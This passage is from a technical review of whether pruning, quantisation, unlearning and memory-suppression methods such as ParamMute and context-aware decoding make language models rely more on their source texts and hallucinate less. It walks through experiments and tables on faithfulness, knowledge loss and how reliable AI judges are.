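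The difference in copying is small, and the source also influenced OPT more on news articles (85.2 against 77.9). Knowledge of PubMed may therefore explain only part of the gap. In a separate test of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the source generally influenced larger models less, although the trend was uneven. This fits the idea that a model with more stored knowledge relies less on its source.

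The measure has drawbacks for pruned models. Flemings and colleagues point out that a more confident model gets a lower score. Pruning usually makes a model less confident, so it could raise the score even if the model lost no particular facts. Influence was also greatest on the first ten tokens of a response, so summaries of different lengths aren't directly comparable. And because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a word counts as influenced even if the source made it less likely. If the source lowered the probability of "Boston" from 0.6 to 0.3 but the model still wrote it, the hallucination would add 0.69 to the score unless the formula kept the sign.

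The same two probabilities can be used to reduce the influence of memory while a model is writing. Context-aware decoding, the method tested in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), does this without changing any weights. In Flemings and colleagues' version, each word's score becomes

new score = λ × (score with the source) + (1 − λ) × (score without it)

Setting λ to 1.5 multiplies a word's score with the source by 1.5, then subtracts half of its score without the source. Suppose "Boston" scores 3 with the source and 4 without it, while "Bolton" scores 2.5 and 0. Normally the model would prefer "Boston". The adjustment gives "Boston" 2.5 and "Bolton" 3.75, so the model prefers "Bolton" instead.

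Applying this method to Llama 3 8B on news articles raised the average influence of the source from 64.6 to 99.0 and an automatic faithfulness score from 58.5 to 71.9. The number of summaries that took at least half their tokens directly from the source also rose from 285 to 429 out of 1,000. Reducing memory's contribution can therefore increase copying, as the lost-knowledge explanation requires. But the method subtracts general habits of wording as well as facts, and the faithfulness score may reward copying.

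### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The pruning study lacks three controls, and the two explanations predict different results for each.

| Experiment | If lost facts matter | If only weaker paraphrasing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Make the original model copy as much as the pruned one | The pruned model may still hallucinate less | Both hallucinate equally often |
| Alter facts in the source and test whether the pruned model still remembers the originals | It follows the source more, mainly on facts it has forgotten | It follows the source more on remembered and forgotten facts alike |
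| Erase only chosen facts | Fewer hallucinations about those facts | No change |

A reward like Dreyer and colleagues' could be used to match the models' overlap with the source in the first experiment. If the pruned model still hallucinated less, copying couldn't be the whole explanation. If the two models hallucinated equally often, the result would be harder to interpret, because lost knowledge might work by making models copy more, and matching the amount of copying would hide that effect.

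A model that simply copies will follow an altered source whether or not it has forgotten the fact. Tests with altered sources, such as the question set that Longpre and colleagues created and *Trusting Your Evidence* used, therefore need closed-book questions to check whether the model still knows the fact. They also need the original model's answers, because that model may already have followed the source on the rare facts that pruning erases.

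Erasing chosen facts is the most direct test, because it changes the supposed cause and leaves the rest of the model as it was. For example, researchers could erase the birthplaces of 100 boxers from a model, then compare its summaries of articles about them with its summaries of articles about 100 other boxers. They would have to check that the model could still paraphrase as well as before, since losing that ability could also make it copy more.

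## Does the effect appear in newer models and other kinds of compression?

The five models in the original study are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. We found no study that repeats the original test on current dense models. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up, and shares an author, Nikolaos Aletras, with the original study. In reviewing earlier work, Yamaguchi and colleagues say that pruning reduced hallucination by forcing models to rely on the source, although this was only a hypothesis in 2024. Their own results are much less favourable to pruning.

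### Removing whole experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward layer in each block with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This makes the model fast, but all the experts have to stay in memory. Expert pruning saves memory by deleting some of them. It keeps M = (1 − p)N of the N experts in a layer, where p is the pruning ratio, and the router selects from those that remain.

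In theory, expert pruning should make a model rely more on its source. If feed-forward layers store facts and attention heads read the source, pruning experts removes only parts that store facts and leaves the attention heads intact.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which experts to keep. One was random, and the other five scored each expert on a sample of text. In a hypothetical example, the router picks expert A for 100 tokens, with a weight (the gate value) of 0.1 and an output of norm 2, and expert B for 10 tokens, with a gate value of 0.6 and an output of norm 3.

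| Criterion | How it scores an expert | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of times chosen | 100 | 10 |
| Gate | Sum of gate values | 10 | 6 |
| EAN | Sum of output norms | 200 | 30 |
| REAP | Average of gate value × output norm | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| EASY-EP | Sum of gate value × output norm × change in the token's vector (here 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B) | 2 | 5.4 |

The first three criteria rank A, the generalist, above B, a specialist that matters a great deal for a few tokens, while REAP and EASY-EP rank B higher. If specialists hold rare facts, the choice of criterion should affect how much knowledge a model loses.

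The group pruned GPT-OSS 20B (32 experts), Qwen3 30B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (128 each), and Qwen3.6 35B (256). They scored the experts on 128 biomedical examples, repeated this with three different samples, and raised the pruning ratio in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

The models then summarised reports of clinical trials (the RCT dataset) and wrote related-work sections for scientific papers, using each paper's abstract and the articles it cites (Multi-XScience). They also summarised 50 documents from Multi-News+, which combines several news reports on the same event.

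Three AI models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) judged the summaries for hallucinations in two ways. For the absolute rate, they labelled each summary faithful or hallucinated. For the relative rate, they compared the pruned model's summary with the original model's and chose the one with more hallucinations. A relative rate of 0.5 means no difference, and a lower rate favours the pruned model. They also answered similar questions about omissions, repetition and alignment with the source.

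### Biomedical summaries stayed about the same

With up to half of the experts removed, most biomedical summaries were about as reliable as before, but not more reliable. The Frequency, Gate, REAP and EASY-EP pruning methods gave similar results, so there is no sign that removing specialized experts helped. Random pruning and EAN did damage with fewer experts removed.

Some models were exceptions too. When EASY-EP removed half of Nemotron 3's experts, the share of its Multi-XScience texts with hallucinations rose from 20.1% to 44.7%. For GPT-OSS, the share rose from 10.5% at a pruning ratio of 37.5% to 17.3% at 50%. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS hallucinates more after pruning because each of its few experts holds more of the model's capacity. Nemotron 3 combines attention with Mamba layers, another mechanism for carrying information along a text, and they suspect that pruning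 upsets the balance between the parts.

These results are harder to interpret because the group scored experts on biomedical examples, so pruning probably kept much of the models' biomedical knowledge. If so, the hypothesis predicts little change in biomedical summaries and an improvement on news, where the models should have lost more knowledge.

### News summaries got worse

On news, hallucination rose steadily with pruning. GPT-OSS's rate rose from 1.3% to an average of 11.1% with 37.5% of its experts removed. Qwen3.6 withstood the most pruning, but its rate still rose from 2.7% to 12.2% with 62.5% removed. Across the non-random methods, the rank correlation between pruning ratio and absolute hallucination rate was 0.88 to 0.93.

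The original models had little room to improve. With three judges and 50 documents, 1.3% is only two of 150 verdicts. The prompt also told the models to leave out anything the source didn't support, which may have already prevented many of the errors that losing knowledge could have reduced.

Pruning also damaged much more than factual knowledge. GPT-OSS lost about a third of its average performance on four general tests when only 12.5% of its experts were removed. Removing 50% of Qwen3.6's experts with EASY-EP cut its score on a coding test from 97% to 8%. Deleting an expert sends its tokens to other experts that may not suit them, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT remove weights from every component but keep all the components. The news results therefore show that this kind of damage increases hallucination, which could hide any benefit from forgetting.

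One result does resemble the 2024 finding. After EASY-EP removed half its experts, Qwen3.6 had a relative hallucination rate of 0.367 on news, and the judges rated its summaries as better aligned with the source in 64.7% of pairs. Its absolute hallucination rate was 3.1%, almost the same as before pruning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then scored the experts on general text as well as biomedical text. This raised the pruned model's general performance from 69% to 92% of the original's, but its relative hallucination rate on news also rose, to 0.510. A supporter of the hypothesis could say that the model kept more general knowledge and so relied less on the articles.

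In the biomedical results, by contrast, losing more medical knowledge evidently didn't make the model more faithful to medical sources. At a pruning ratio of 75%, adding general text made the model worse at medical questions, yet its hallucination rate on Multi-XScience doubled from 17.9% to 35.8%. The news comparison also used only 50 documents, and its results varied considerably between the three samples.

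### When a worse summary wins the comparison

The two ways of judging can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6 on Multi-XScience as EASY-EP removed more of its experts.

| | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative hallucination rate | 0.507 | 0.204 |
| Summaries judged to contain hallucinations | 11.9% | 17.9% |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.476 and 12.1% for the 50% model, which doesn't affect the pattern.)

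Heavier pruning made the model appear far more faithful than the original on the relative measure, but its average output shrank from 204.9 words to 97.4 at 75% pruning, and the judges usually found that it left out more crucial information. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this summary collapse. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS showed it too, with outputs about 27–29% shorter.

Pairwise judging can favor a model whose output has collapsed, because the judges choose the summary with more hallucinations regardless of how many statements each one makes. Suppose an original summary makes ten statements, two of them unsupported, and a pruned model's summary makes four, one of them unsupported. The pruned summary wins because it has fewer hallucinations, even though 25% of its statements are unsupported, compared with 20% of the original's.

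Labelling whole summaries also favours short ones, because they have fewer chances to go wrong. If each of n statements has the same independent probability e of being unsupported, the probability that a summary contains at least one hallucination is

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose that the 50% model's summaries make ten statements and the 75% model's make five, roughly in line with the fall in length from the original model. Rates of 11.9% and 17.9% then correspond to e of about 1.3% and 3.9%. The error rate per statement would have tripled even though the pairwise score improved.

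Some of the disagreement may also come from how the prompts are worded. The pairwise question is about unsupported content, but the prompt for the absolute judgement refers to "contradictions" between the summary and its source. An addition from memory that contradicts nothing, like Khan's Olympic medal, might therefore count only in the pairwise comparison.

Yamaguchi and colleagues based their pairwise questions on those in the 2024 human evaluation, so the earlier evaluation was open to the same bias. Its readers also found that pruned Llama-2 7B left out more crucial information. However, the 2024 models had lost half their weights, and collapse on this scale appeared only when three-quarters of the experts were removed. The 2024 readers could also call a pair a draw, while the AI judges had to choose. Counting errors per statement would show how much of pruned Llama-2's advantage came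 from saying less.

SummaC is less exposed to this problem, because leaving out a well-supported sentence doesn't raise a summary's score.

Heavily pruned models failed differently on news. Most repeated themselves, which made their summaries up to 149 words longer on average but no more faithful. ROUGE-L and BERTScore stayed within 2% of their original values up to a pruning ratio of 62.5%, so neither revealed the problem.

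### The judges were least reliable where it mattered most

Three doctoral students checked 30 of the summaries by hand. The table gives their agreement with the AI judges as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Experts removed | Summaries | Absolute: AI and human | Relative: AI and human | Relative: human and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 8 | 0.006 | 0.238 | 0.366 |
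| 37.5–50% | 9 | 0.738 | −0.012 | 0.260 |
| 62.5% or more | 13 | 0.644 | 0.605 | 0.733 |

The judges could recognise a badly damaged summary. But at moderate pruning ratios, the ones closest to those in the 2024 study, their pairwise choices matched the students' no better than chance, and the students often disagreed with each other. A relative rate near 0.5 might therefore mean that pruning made no difference, or that the judges couldn't detect it. Each group had only eight or nine summaries, so the agreement figures are very rough.

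When Qwen3, with a quarter of its experts removed, summarized a trial report, it changed a concentration from ng/ml to mg/ml, a unit a million times larger. Only one of the judges, Claude, marked the summary as unfaithful. The source had the right unit, so this looks more like a failure of reading or copying than interference from a stored fact.

### What pruning does to newer dense models

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression techniques on dense models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that knowledge survived better than reasoning. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, for example, Llama kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score.

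That would count against the hypothesis that compressed models rely more on their source because they have lost facts. But the knowledge tests are all multiple-choice, and several of them test common sense. Wang and Bagci showed that correct guesses can make performance on a task look robust. In the next table, we subtract the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, a set of academic questions with four options each, before calculating how much of its performance Llama kept.

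| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy | MMLU kept, after allowing for guesses | GSM8K (arithmetic) accuracy | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 100% | 76.8% | 100% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48.3% | 64% | 36.9% | 48% |
| Wanda, 50% | 40.6% | 43% | 19.5% | 25% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 9% | 9.3% | 12% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 7% | 4.4% | 6% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4% | 100% | 71.6% | 93% |

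The 2:4 pattern, which gave the lowest SummaC risk ratios in 2024, leaves Llama 3.1 8B scoring barely above chance on MMLU. So pruning can still remove much of a newer dense model's knowledge, though it removes about as much of its arithmetic ability. Qwen 2.5 7B loses less, keeping 63% of its MMLU performance under Wanda's 2:4 pattern.

Tests that require written answers may show losses that multiple-choice tests miss. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) tested a pruned 70-billion-parameter reasoning model on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, without giving it a source. Its performance collapsed between 30% and 40% sparsity, a lower level than on competition mathematics.

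Von Rad and colleagues also used two groups of tests from TrustLLM, an older benchmark. Judging by the benchmark's labels, the first group ("internal") measures what a model knows, and the second ("external") measures how well it checks claims against supplied evidence. Wanda at 50% cut Llama's average on the first group from 51.8 to 34.3 but barely changed its average on the second, which went from 66.8 to 66.6. Qwen's average fell from 58.0 to 49.0 on the first group and rose from 63.7 to 66.1 on the second.

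This result is consistent with the hypothesis, since the models lost knowledge but could still use evidence. But the two groups of tests differ in more than whether they provide evidence. Checking a claim involves choosing among a few verdicts, so a damaged model can guess. Each dataset also contains only 100 questions, and Wanda with the 2:4 pattern reduced Llama's score on the evidence tests too, to 50.4.

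Another of their experiments complicates the idea that facts sit mainly in feed-forward layers. They removed the same number of weights from either Llama's attention layers or its feed-forward layers. Llama kept 92.9% of its knowledge score after losing attention weights and 96.9% after losing feed-forward weights. Jin and colleagues found the opposite, but they removed more weights from the feed-forward layers than from the attention layers. The newer experiment removed a larger share of the attention weights, about half of them, compared with only an eighth of the feed-forward weights.

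The text used to choose which weights to remove matters for dense models too. When von Rad and colleagues gave SparseGPT mathematics and science questions instead of web pages, the pruned Llama's MMLU accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% at the same sparsity. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing summaries from models pruned with different texts, so that the models have lost the same number of weights but different amounts of knowledge. They would still have to check that the models read and paraphrased equally well, because the change of text also raised arithmetic accuracy from 36.9% to 55.0%.

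### Truthfulness without a source

Compression could make a model more faithful to its source but less truthful. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, pruned three models with Wanda at 50% sparsity. A simple classifier then used the models' internal vectors to tell true statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India," from false ones. Its average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 94.2% to 87.2% for Llama-2 13B.

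The models' answers also got worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 67.8% to 60.1% for Llama-2 13B and from 60.1% to 55.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of informative answers fell too, so the pruned models don't seem to have simply become more willing to say that they didn't know.

The models had no source in either test, so the results concern factuality, and pruned models might still write more faithful summaries. The results suggest that a pruned model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with false information. In a summary, that would be harmless only if the source reliably supplied the missing knowledge.

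### Quantised models and their sources

Quantisation is a useful comparison because it changes every weight but, at 8 or 4 bits, usually removes few facts. In the table above, 4-bit GPTQ left Llama's MMLU score intact. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) likewise reports that nearly all 4-bit models could still tell true from false for most kinds of statement, while one 2-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 40% of its performance.

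Compression seems to damage recall of exact names more easily. In *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), 8-bit models invented software package names somewhat more often than the original models, and 4-bit models did so much more often, especially the smaller ones. This error would be expected if compression had weakened a model's memory of a rare fact and the prompt didn't supply it.

If losing stored facts made models more faithful to a source, 4-bit models should show at least a small gain. When Yamaguchi and colleagues quantised their half-pruned Qwen3.6 to 4 bits, its hallucination rates on biomedical texts barely changed (1.5% to 1.7% on trials, 12.1% to 12.5% on Multi-XScience). On news, the rate rose from 3.1% to 7.8%, and the pruned model's advantage in pairwise comparisons disappeared. These results come from a single model that pruning had already damaged. *Attestable Audits* (2025) compared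 summaries of BBC articles from 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit models, but measured only their similarity to reference summaries, which was 0.443, 0.488 and 0.490 respectively.

Long sources may be a particular problem for quantised models. *Evaluating Zero-Shot Long-Context LLM Compression* (2024) found that the error from pruning a long-context version of Llama-2 7B stayed stable as the text got longer, while the error from quantisation grew. Storing the roughly 2% of weight groups with the largest weights at 8 bits stopped this growth. Using distant parts of a text may therefore depend on a few large weights, which pruning normally keeps and quantisation rounds. This gives some support to the claim that pruning spares a model's ability to read its source, but the study tested an old model and measured general prediction error, not faithfulness. *Does quantization affect models' performance on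 long-context tasks?* (2025) studied the same problem in later models, and Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, cite it for accuracy losses of up to 59%.

In their own experiment, Asad and colleagues compressed Qwen2.5 7B's representation of the source and left its weights unchanged. A system can store the keys and values that attention heads compute for a passage, to avoid processing it again. Rounding them to 4 bits makes the representation of the source less precise but leaves the knowledge in the weights intact, which is almost the reverse of what pruning is supposed to do.

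The group asked questions from two datasets, RGB and HotpotQA, and supplied one, three or five retrieved passages with each. An AI judge decided whether the passages supported each answer. Almost nothing changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits answers became less accurate and less well supported. Even among answers whose correctness hadn't changed, support got worse in 231 cases and better in 24 on RGB, and worse in 173 and better in 31 on HotpotQA. The damage on RGB was greater when more of the passages were irrelevant.

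The 4-bit model also answered more often when it had too little evidence. HotpotQA questions need facts from at least two passages, so a model given only one should often decline. The uncompressed model declined 51.3% of the time and the 4-bit model 31.7%, and some of the extra answers were correct. The model may have recalled those answers from memory or guessed them. Asad and colleagues didn't ask the questions without passages, which would have helped to distinguish recall from guessing.

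## What happens when stored knowledge is suppressed on purpose?

Compression removes facts as a side effect, and it also weakens arithmetic and some reading ability, so it is hard to tell whether a change in hallucination comes from lost knowledge. Other researchers have targeted stored knowledge directly. They have switched off the layers that seem to supply it, trained models to forget chosen facts, or reduced its influence while a model writes. If weaker memory makes a model rely more on its source, these experiments should show it more clearly than pruning does.

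### How ParamMute finds and mutes layers

Huang and colleagues designed ParamMute to make Llama 3 8B follow the passages it receives. The method finds feed-forward layers that are unusually active when the model answers unfaithfully, switches them off, and then trains the model to rely more on the source.

Finding the layers requires answers that disagree with a passage. Using the method outlined earlier, the group asked each of about 52,700 questions from six datasets five times and kept answers that appeared at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared each answer with a genuine passage. The 8,155 conflicts that both models identified form the test set, CoFaithfulQA. Human annotators agreed with the two models in about 90% of the cases they checked.

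The group also checked how the strength of a memory affects its influence. In conflicts where the model had given its most frequent answer only once in five attempts, it repeated that answer 3% of the time when it had the passage. This rate rose as the model's answers became more consistent, which supports the idea that weak memories interfere less. Consistency also measures a memory's strength more directly than a subject's popularity does.

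For each feed-forward layer, Huang and colleagues calculated the share of coefficients aⱼ above zero and averaged it over the words of an answer. They then took the difference between the two groups of answers:

ΔR = average share in answers that conflict with the passage − average share in answers that agree with it

The largest gaps were typically 60–85% of the way through the model, and the pattern also appeared in Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

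However, the model gave the answers in both groups without a passage. The passages are accurate, so the answers that conflict with them are wrong memories and the answers that agree are correct ones. A layer could therefore be more active because the question was harder, not because the model was relying more on memory.

The second step multiplies the output of the chosen layers by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

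FFN(x) = λ(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ)

At λ = 1 the layer works normally, and at λ = 0 it contributes nothing. Huang and colleagues set λ = 0 for the eight layers with the largest gaps, a quarter of the model's feed-forward layers. This made the conflicting answers less likely, as intended. The results for the agreeing answers are inconsistent in their appendix, where one passage says they became more likely and another says slightly less likely.

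The last step trains the altered model with two losses of equal weight. One rewards the correct answer when the passage is present. The other is

loss = max(0, γ − [log P(y | q, c) − log P(y | q)])

where y is the correct answer, q the question and c the passage. The part in square brackets is the source's influence, as Flemings and colleagues define it, but with its sign kept. In the earlier example, the influence on "Bolton" was 0.29 for a model that remembered Khan's birthplace and 2.77 for one that had forgotten it. With γ = 1, the loss is 0.71 for the first model and zero for the second.

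During training, γ rises from 1 to 5. At γ = 5, even a model that is certain of the answer with the passage incurs a loss unless it gives that answer a probability below about 0.7% without the passage. The training therefore also suppresses memory, including correct memories.

### How much of the gain comes from suppression?

On ConFiQA, a benchmark of questions with altered passages, ParamMute raised context recall (ConR, the share of answers that match the source) by 54.63 percentage points over the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with passages, with every layer active, achieved most of that gain. The table gives averages over each benchmark's parts. KAFT is a fine-tuning method that uses both genuine and altered passages.

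| Llama 3 8B | CoFaithfulQA: matches source | CoFaithfulQA: matches memory | ConFiQA: matches source | ConFiQA: matches memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.4% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% | 67.1% | 9.3% |
| KAFT | 69.2% | 6.9% | 71.0% | 9.7% |
| ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% | 69.8% | 8.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 51.9 points on ConFiQA, and KAFT scored higher than ParamMute. (Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model's score is 22.5%, which would reduce ParamMute's gain to 47.3 points.) ParamMute gave the fewest answers from memory on both benchmarks, but the margin was about a percentage point or less.

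Huang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method and measured the effect on CoFaithfulQA.

| Version | Matches source | Matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full ParamMute | 69.54% | 6.18% |
| Same training, nothing switched off | 69.47% | 7.01% |
| Random feed-forward layers off | 67.65% | 7.20% |
| Lowest feed-forward layers off | 62.29% | 7.15% |
| Attention off in the chosen blocks | 68.35% | 6.81% |
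| Chosen layers off, no "adaptation" | 68.57% | 6.32% |

Switching off the chosen layers reduced remembered answers by 0.83 points but increased answers from the source by only 0.07 points. Evidently, the model mostly replaced remembered answers with something other than the source's answer, which is possible when it has more than two words to choose from. But the comparison understates the effect that weakening memory can have, because the version with no layers switched off had also been trained not to answer from memory.

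Switching off the random layers, which controls for general damage, made the model worse at using the source and slightly more likely to give the remembered answer. So the small benefit of suppression depends on which layers are switched off, at least in a model that is trained afterwards.

The version without adaptation could be the most important result in the table. The paper calls its training step "adaptation" and describes this version as having only the suppression. Its context recall was 5.2 points higher than the untrained model's, and its rate of remembered answers was 6.3%, down from 10.9%. If this version had no training at all, switching off eight layers caused both changes, which would be strong evidence that weakening memory makes a model use its source more. But neither the paper nor its appendix states whether this version still had some ordinary fine-tuning, which by itself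 produces a similar improvement.

A separate experiment did use a model with no fine-tuning. The share of remembered answers and the memorisation ratio both fell as λ fell, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's use of the source did not get worse. That doesn't follow, because the ratio can fall even when the model gives the source's answer less often. They didn't report context recall for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model's use of the source got worse.

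### What else the muted layers do

As Huang and colleagues switched off more feed-forward layers, answers from memory kept becoming less frequent, but context recall dropped sharply when ten were off. Feed-forward layers evidently help a model use a passage as well as recall facts.

The eight suppressed layers do more than store knowledge. With them off, the trained model solved 9.9% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 63.7% with them on. Its score on CoQA fell from 57.5 to 45.6. The group counts CoQA as a test without context, but its questions normally come with a passage, so part of that fall may be a loss of reading ability.

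Some memories also survive suppression. The group examined 50 wrong answers by hand and found that 11 came from memory, typically dates, counts or names. When they asked those 11 questions five more times, the model gave the same wrong answer every time for eight of them. The surviving memories were therefore mostly firm ones, as one would expect from pruning, which also spares well-known facts.

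### Erasing facts and then giving them back

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to erase chosen facts from a model, supply them in the prompt, and see whether the model uses them. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* because a company may have to remove someone's personal records from a model, but that person may still want the model to use the records when they paste them into a prompt.

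Peng and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on TOFU. They started with versions of Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B that had learned the author profiles, and applied six "unlearning" methods, which are training procedures meant to remove chosen knowledge, to 5% of the profiles. They then asked the models about the authors in that 5%, with and without a passage containing the answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses.

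All six methods made Gemma worse at using the passage, by 15.5% to 100%. The table shows five of them and SimNPO, which the group tested separately.

| Unlearning method (Gemma 2B) | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 38% | 94% |
| UNDIAL | 39% | 82% |
| NPO | 19% | 81% |
| DPO | 14% | 56% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 0% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% |

Broadly, the more completely a method erased the facts, the less well the model could use them afterwards when a passage supplied them. We would expect the opposite if forgetting made models read more carefully. Qwen3 8B answered 97% of the questions correctly from the passage after UNDIAL and 84% after NPO, but only 5% after RMU.

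The failures took different forms. One passage said that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but after NPO, Gemma wrote that she grew up in Tokyo. Gemma had lost the fact and didn't take it from the passage, so it hallucinated a new answer. After RMU, Gemma answered with strings of meaningless syllables.

These methods do more than delete a memory. NPO penalises the model for giving the correct answer to a question, and Peng and colleagues argue that this penalty carries over to prompts that contain the answer. RMU changes the vectors inside the model, by minimising

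‖h(x) − c·u‖²

for text x about the erased facts, where h(x) is the vector at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. Text about Hina Ameen then produces a meaningless vector whether it appears in a question or in a passage. UNDIAL instead trains the model towards altered word probabilities, which may be why it does less harm to reading.

The damage is avoidable. Peng and colleagues added a term to the training that penalises the difference between the new model's word probabilities and the original's whenever the passage is present:

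KL( p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_original(· | q, c) )

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With this term, NPO, RMU and UNDIAL all produced models that answered 95–99% of the questions correctly from the passage. Without it, the models still remembered little more than before, and the RMU models answered only 1% correctly. A model can therefore lose a fact and still read it in a source, but in these experiments models did so reliably only when training protected that ability.

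How knowledge is removed clearly matters. The low-curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues left open-book accuracy almost intact without any such protection. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which chooses weights to remove by maximising the loss on memorised passages, much as GradDiff does with facts. When given memorised text, the model edited with BalancedSubnet mostly produced nonsense, while the one with the low-curvature edit still produced varied prose. Wanda and SparseGPT are more like the low-curvature edit, since they don't train a model to avoid particular answers. The unlearning results are therefore a warning about forcing a model to forget specific content, and they don't show that pruning has the same effect.

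They also leave the main part of the hypothesis untested. In TOFU, the passage repeats what the model had learned, so there was no false memory to correct, and the original models already used the passages almost perfectly. The experiment can show whether a model can still use a passage after forgetting what it learned, but not whether forgetting makes it follow a source it would otherwise ignore.

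One variation did include conflicting information. Gemma received the correct statement together with five false ones, after unlearning with the extra term.

| Method | Correct without any passage | Correct with one true and five false statements |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 36% | 82% |
| NPO | 26% | 62% |
| RMU | 3% | 35% |

(The first column comes from a closely related run.) The models that remembered more were better at picking out the true statement. Three methods are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways, but memory would help here because the prompt gives no indication of which statement to believe.

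### Subtracting memory while the model writes

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone, so it can't damage stored skills. Shi and colleagues, who developed it in *Trusting Your Evidence*, write the adjustment as

new score = (1 + α) × (score with the document) − α × (score without it)

where α equals λ − 1 in Flemings and colleagues' version. In Shi and colleagues' example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an early Llama model still says that the country has won two. The scores below are invented.

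| | "Two" | "Three" | Probability of "Three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| With the document | 3 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |

Shi and colleagues tested eight models from four older families: OPT, GPT-Neo, FLAN-T5 and the first generation of Llama. The method raised Llama 30B's accuracy on Longpre and colleagues' altered passages from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also improved automatic factuality scores for every model's news summaries, raising Llama 30B's score on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 76.8 to 87.8.

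In tests on OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the benefit on altered passages grew with model size, as expected if larger models have more memory to subtract. But on news summaries, the benefit was about the same at every size. If stored facts caused most of the hallucinations in those summaries, larger models should have gained more there too. General habits of wording, which the method also subtracts, may matter more in summarisation.

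Subtraction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer, "Three", scores 3 both with and without the document, while "Two" scores 2 with it and 0 without it. With α = 1, "Three" stays at 3 but "Two" rises to 4, because the method raises the score of any word the document made more likely. On ordinary passages, where memory and source usually agree, subtraction lowered the accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 from 85.5% to 82.5%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to reduce such losses, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) continues the same line of work.

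*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) retested context-aware decoding and ParamMute on newer models, with much less favourable results. It compared them with other methods on ConFiQA. AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that adjusts its strength to the size of the conflict. Context-DPO and CANOE train a model to prefer answers that follow the passage, without switching off any layers. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers across ConFiQA's three parts.

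| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 37.6% | 56.5% | 26.0% |
| Context-aware decoding | 26.9% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| AdaCAD | 41.0% | 63.8% | 33.0% |
| ParamMute | 65.1% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Context-DPO | 70.4% | 56.3% | 37.6% |
| CANOE | 74.8% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Context-aware decoding made all three models worse on ConFiQA, even though the benchmark consists of the kind of conflict the method is meant to resolve. ParamMute did far better, and CANOE scored higher still, by a small margin on Qwen and Mistral and by almost ten points on Llama. The methods that involve training were all trained on other ConFiQA questions, which gave them an advantage over the decoding methods. Directly rewarding a model for following its source seems to work at least as well as suppressing its memory.

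### Letting the model adjust its memory

ParamMute switches off the same layers for every question, whether the memory involved is right or wrong. In June 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, replaced this fixed rule with a small control, or gate, on every feed-forward layer. (Several of them had also worked on ParamMute.) For each token, the gate calculates

g = 2 × sigmoid(w · x + b)

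and the layer adds g × FFN(x) instead of FFN(x). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so g lies between 0 and 2. A value below 1 weakens the layer's contribution, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Both w and b start at zero, which gives g = 1 and leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts only the gates, about 131,000 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

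The gates are trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question and receives one reward for using the required format and another for giving the correct answer. In about half of the training examples, the model's remembered answer is wrong and the passage contains the right one. In the other half, the remembered answer is right, and the passage covers a similar topic but doesn't contain that answer.

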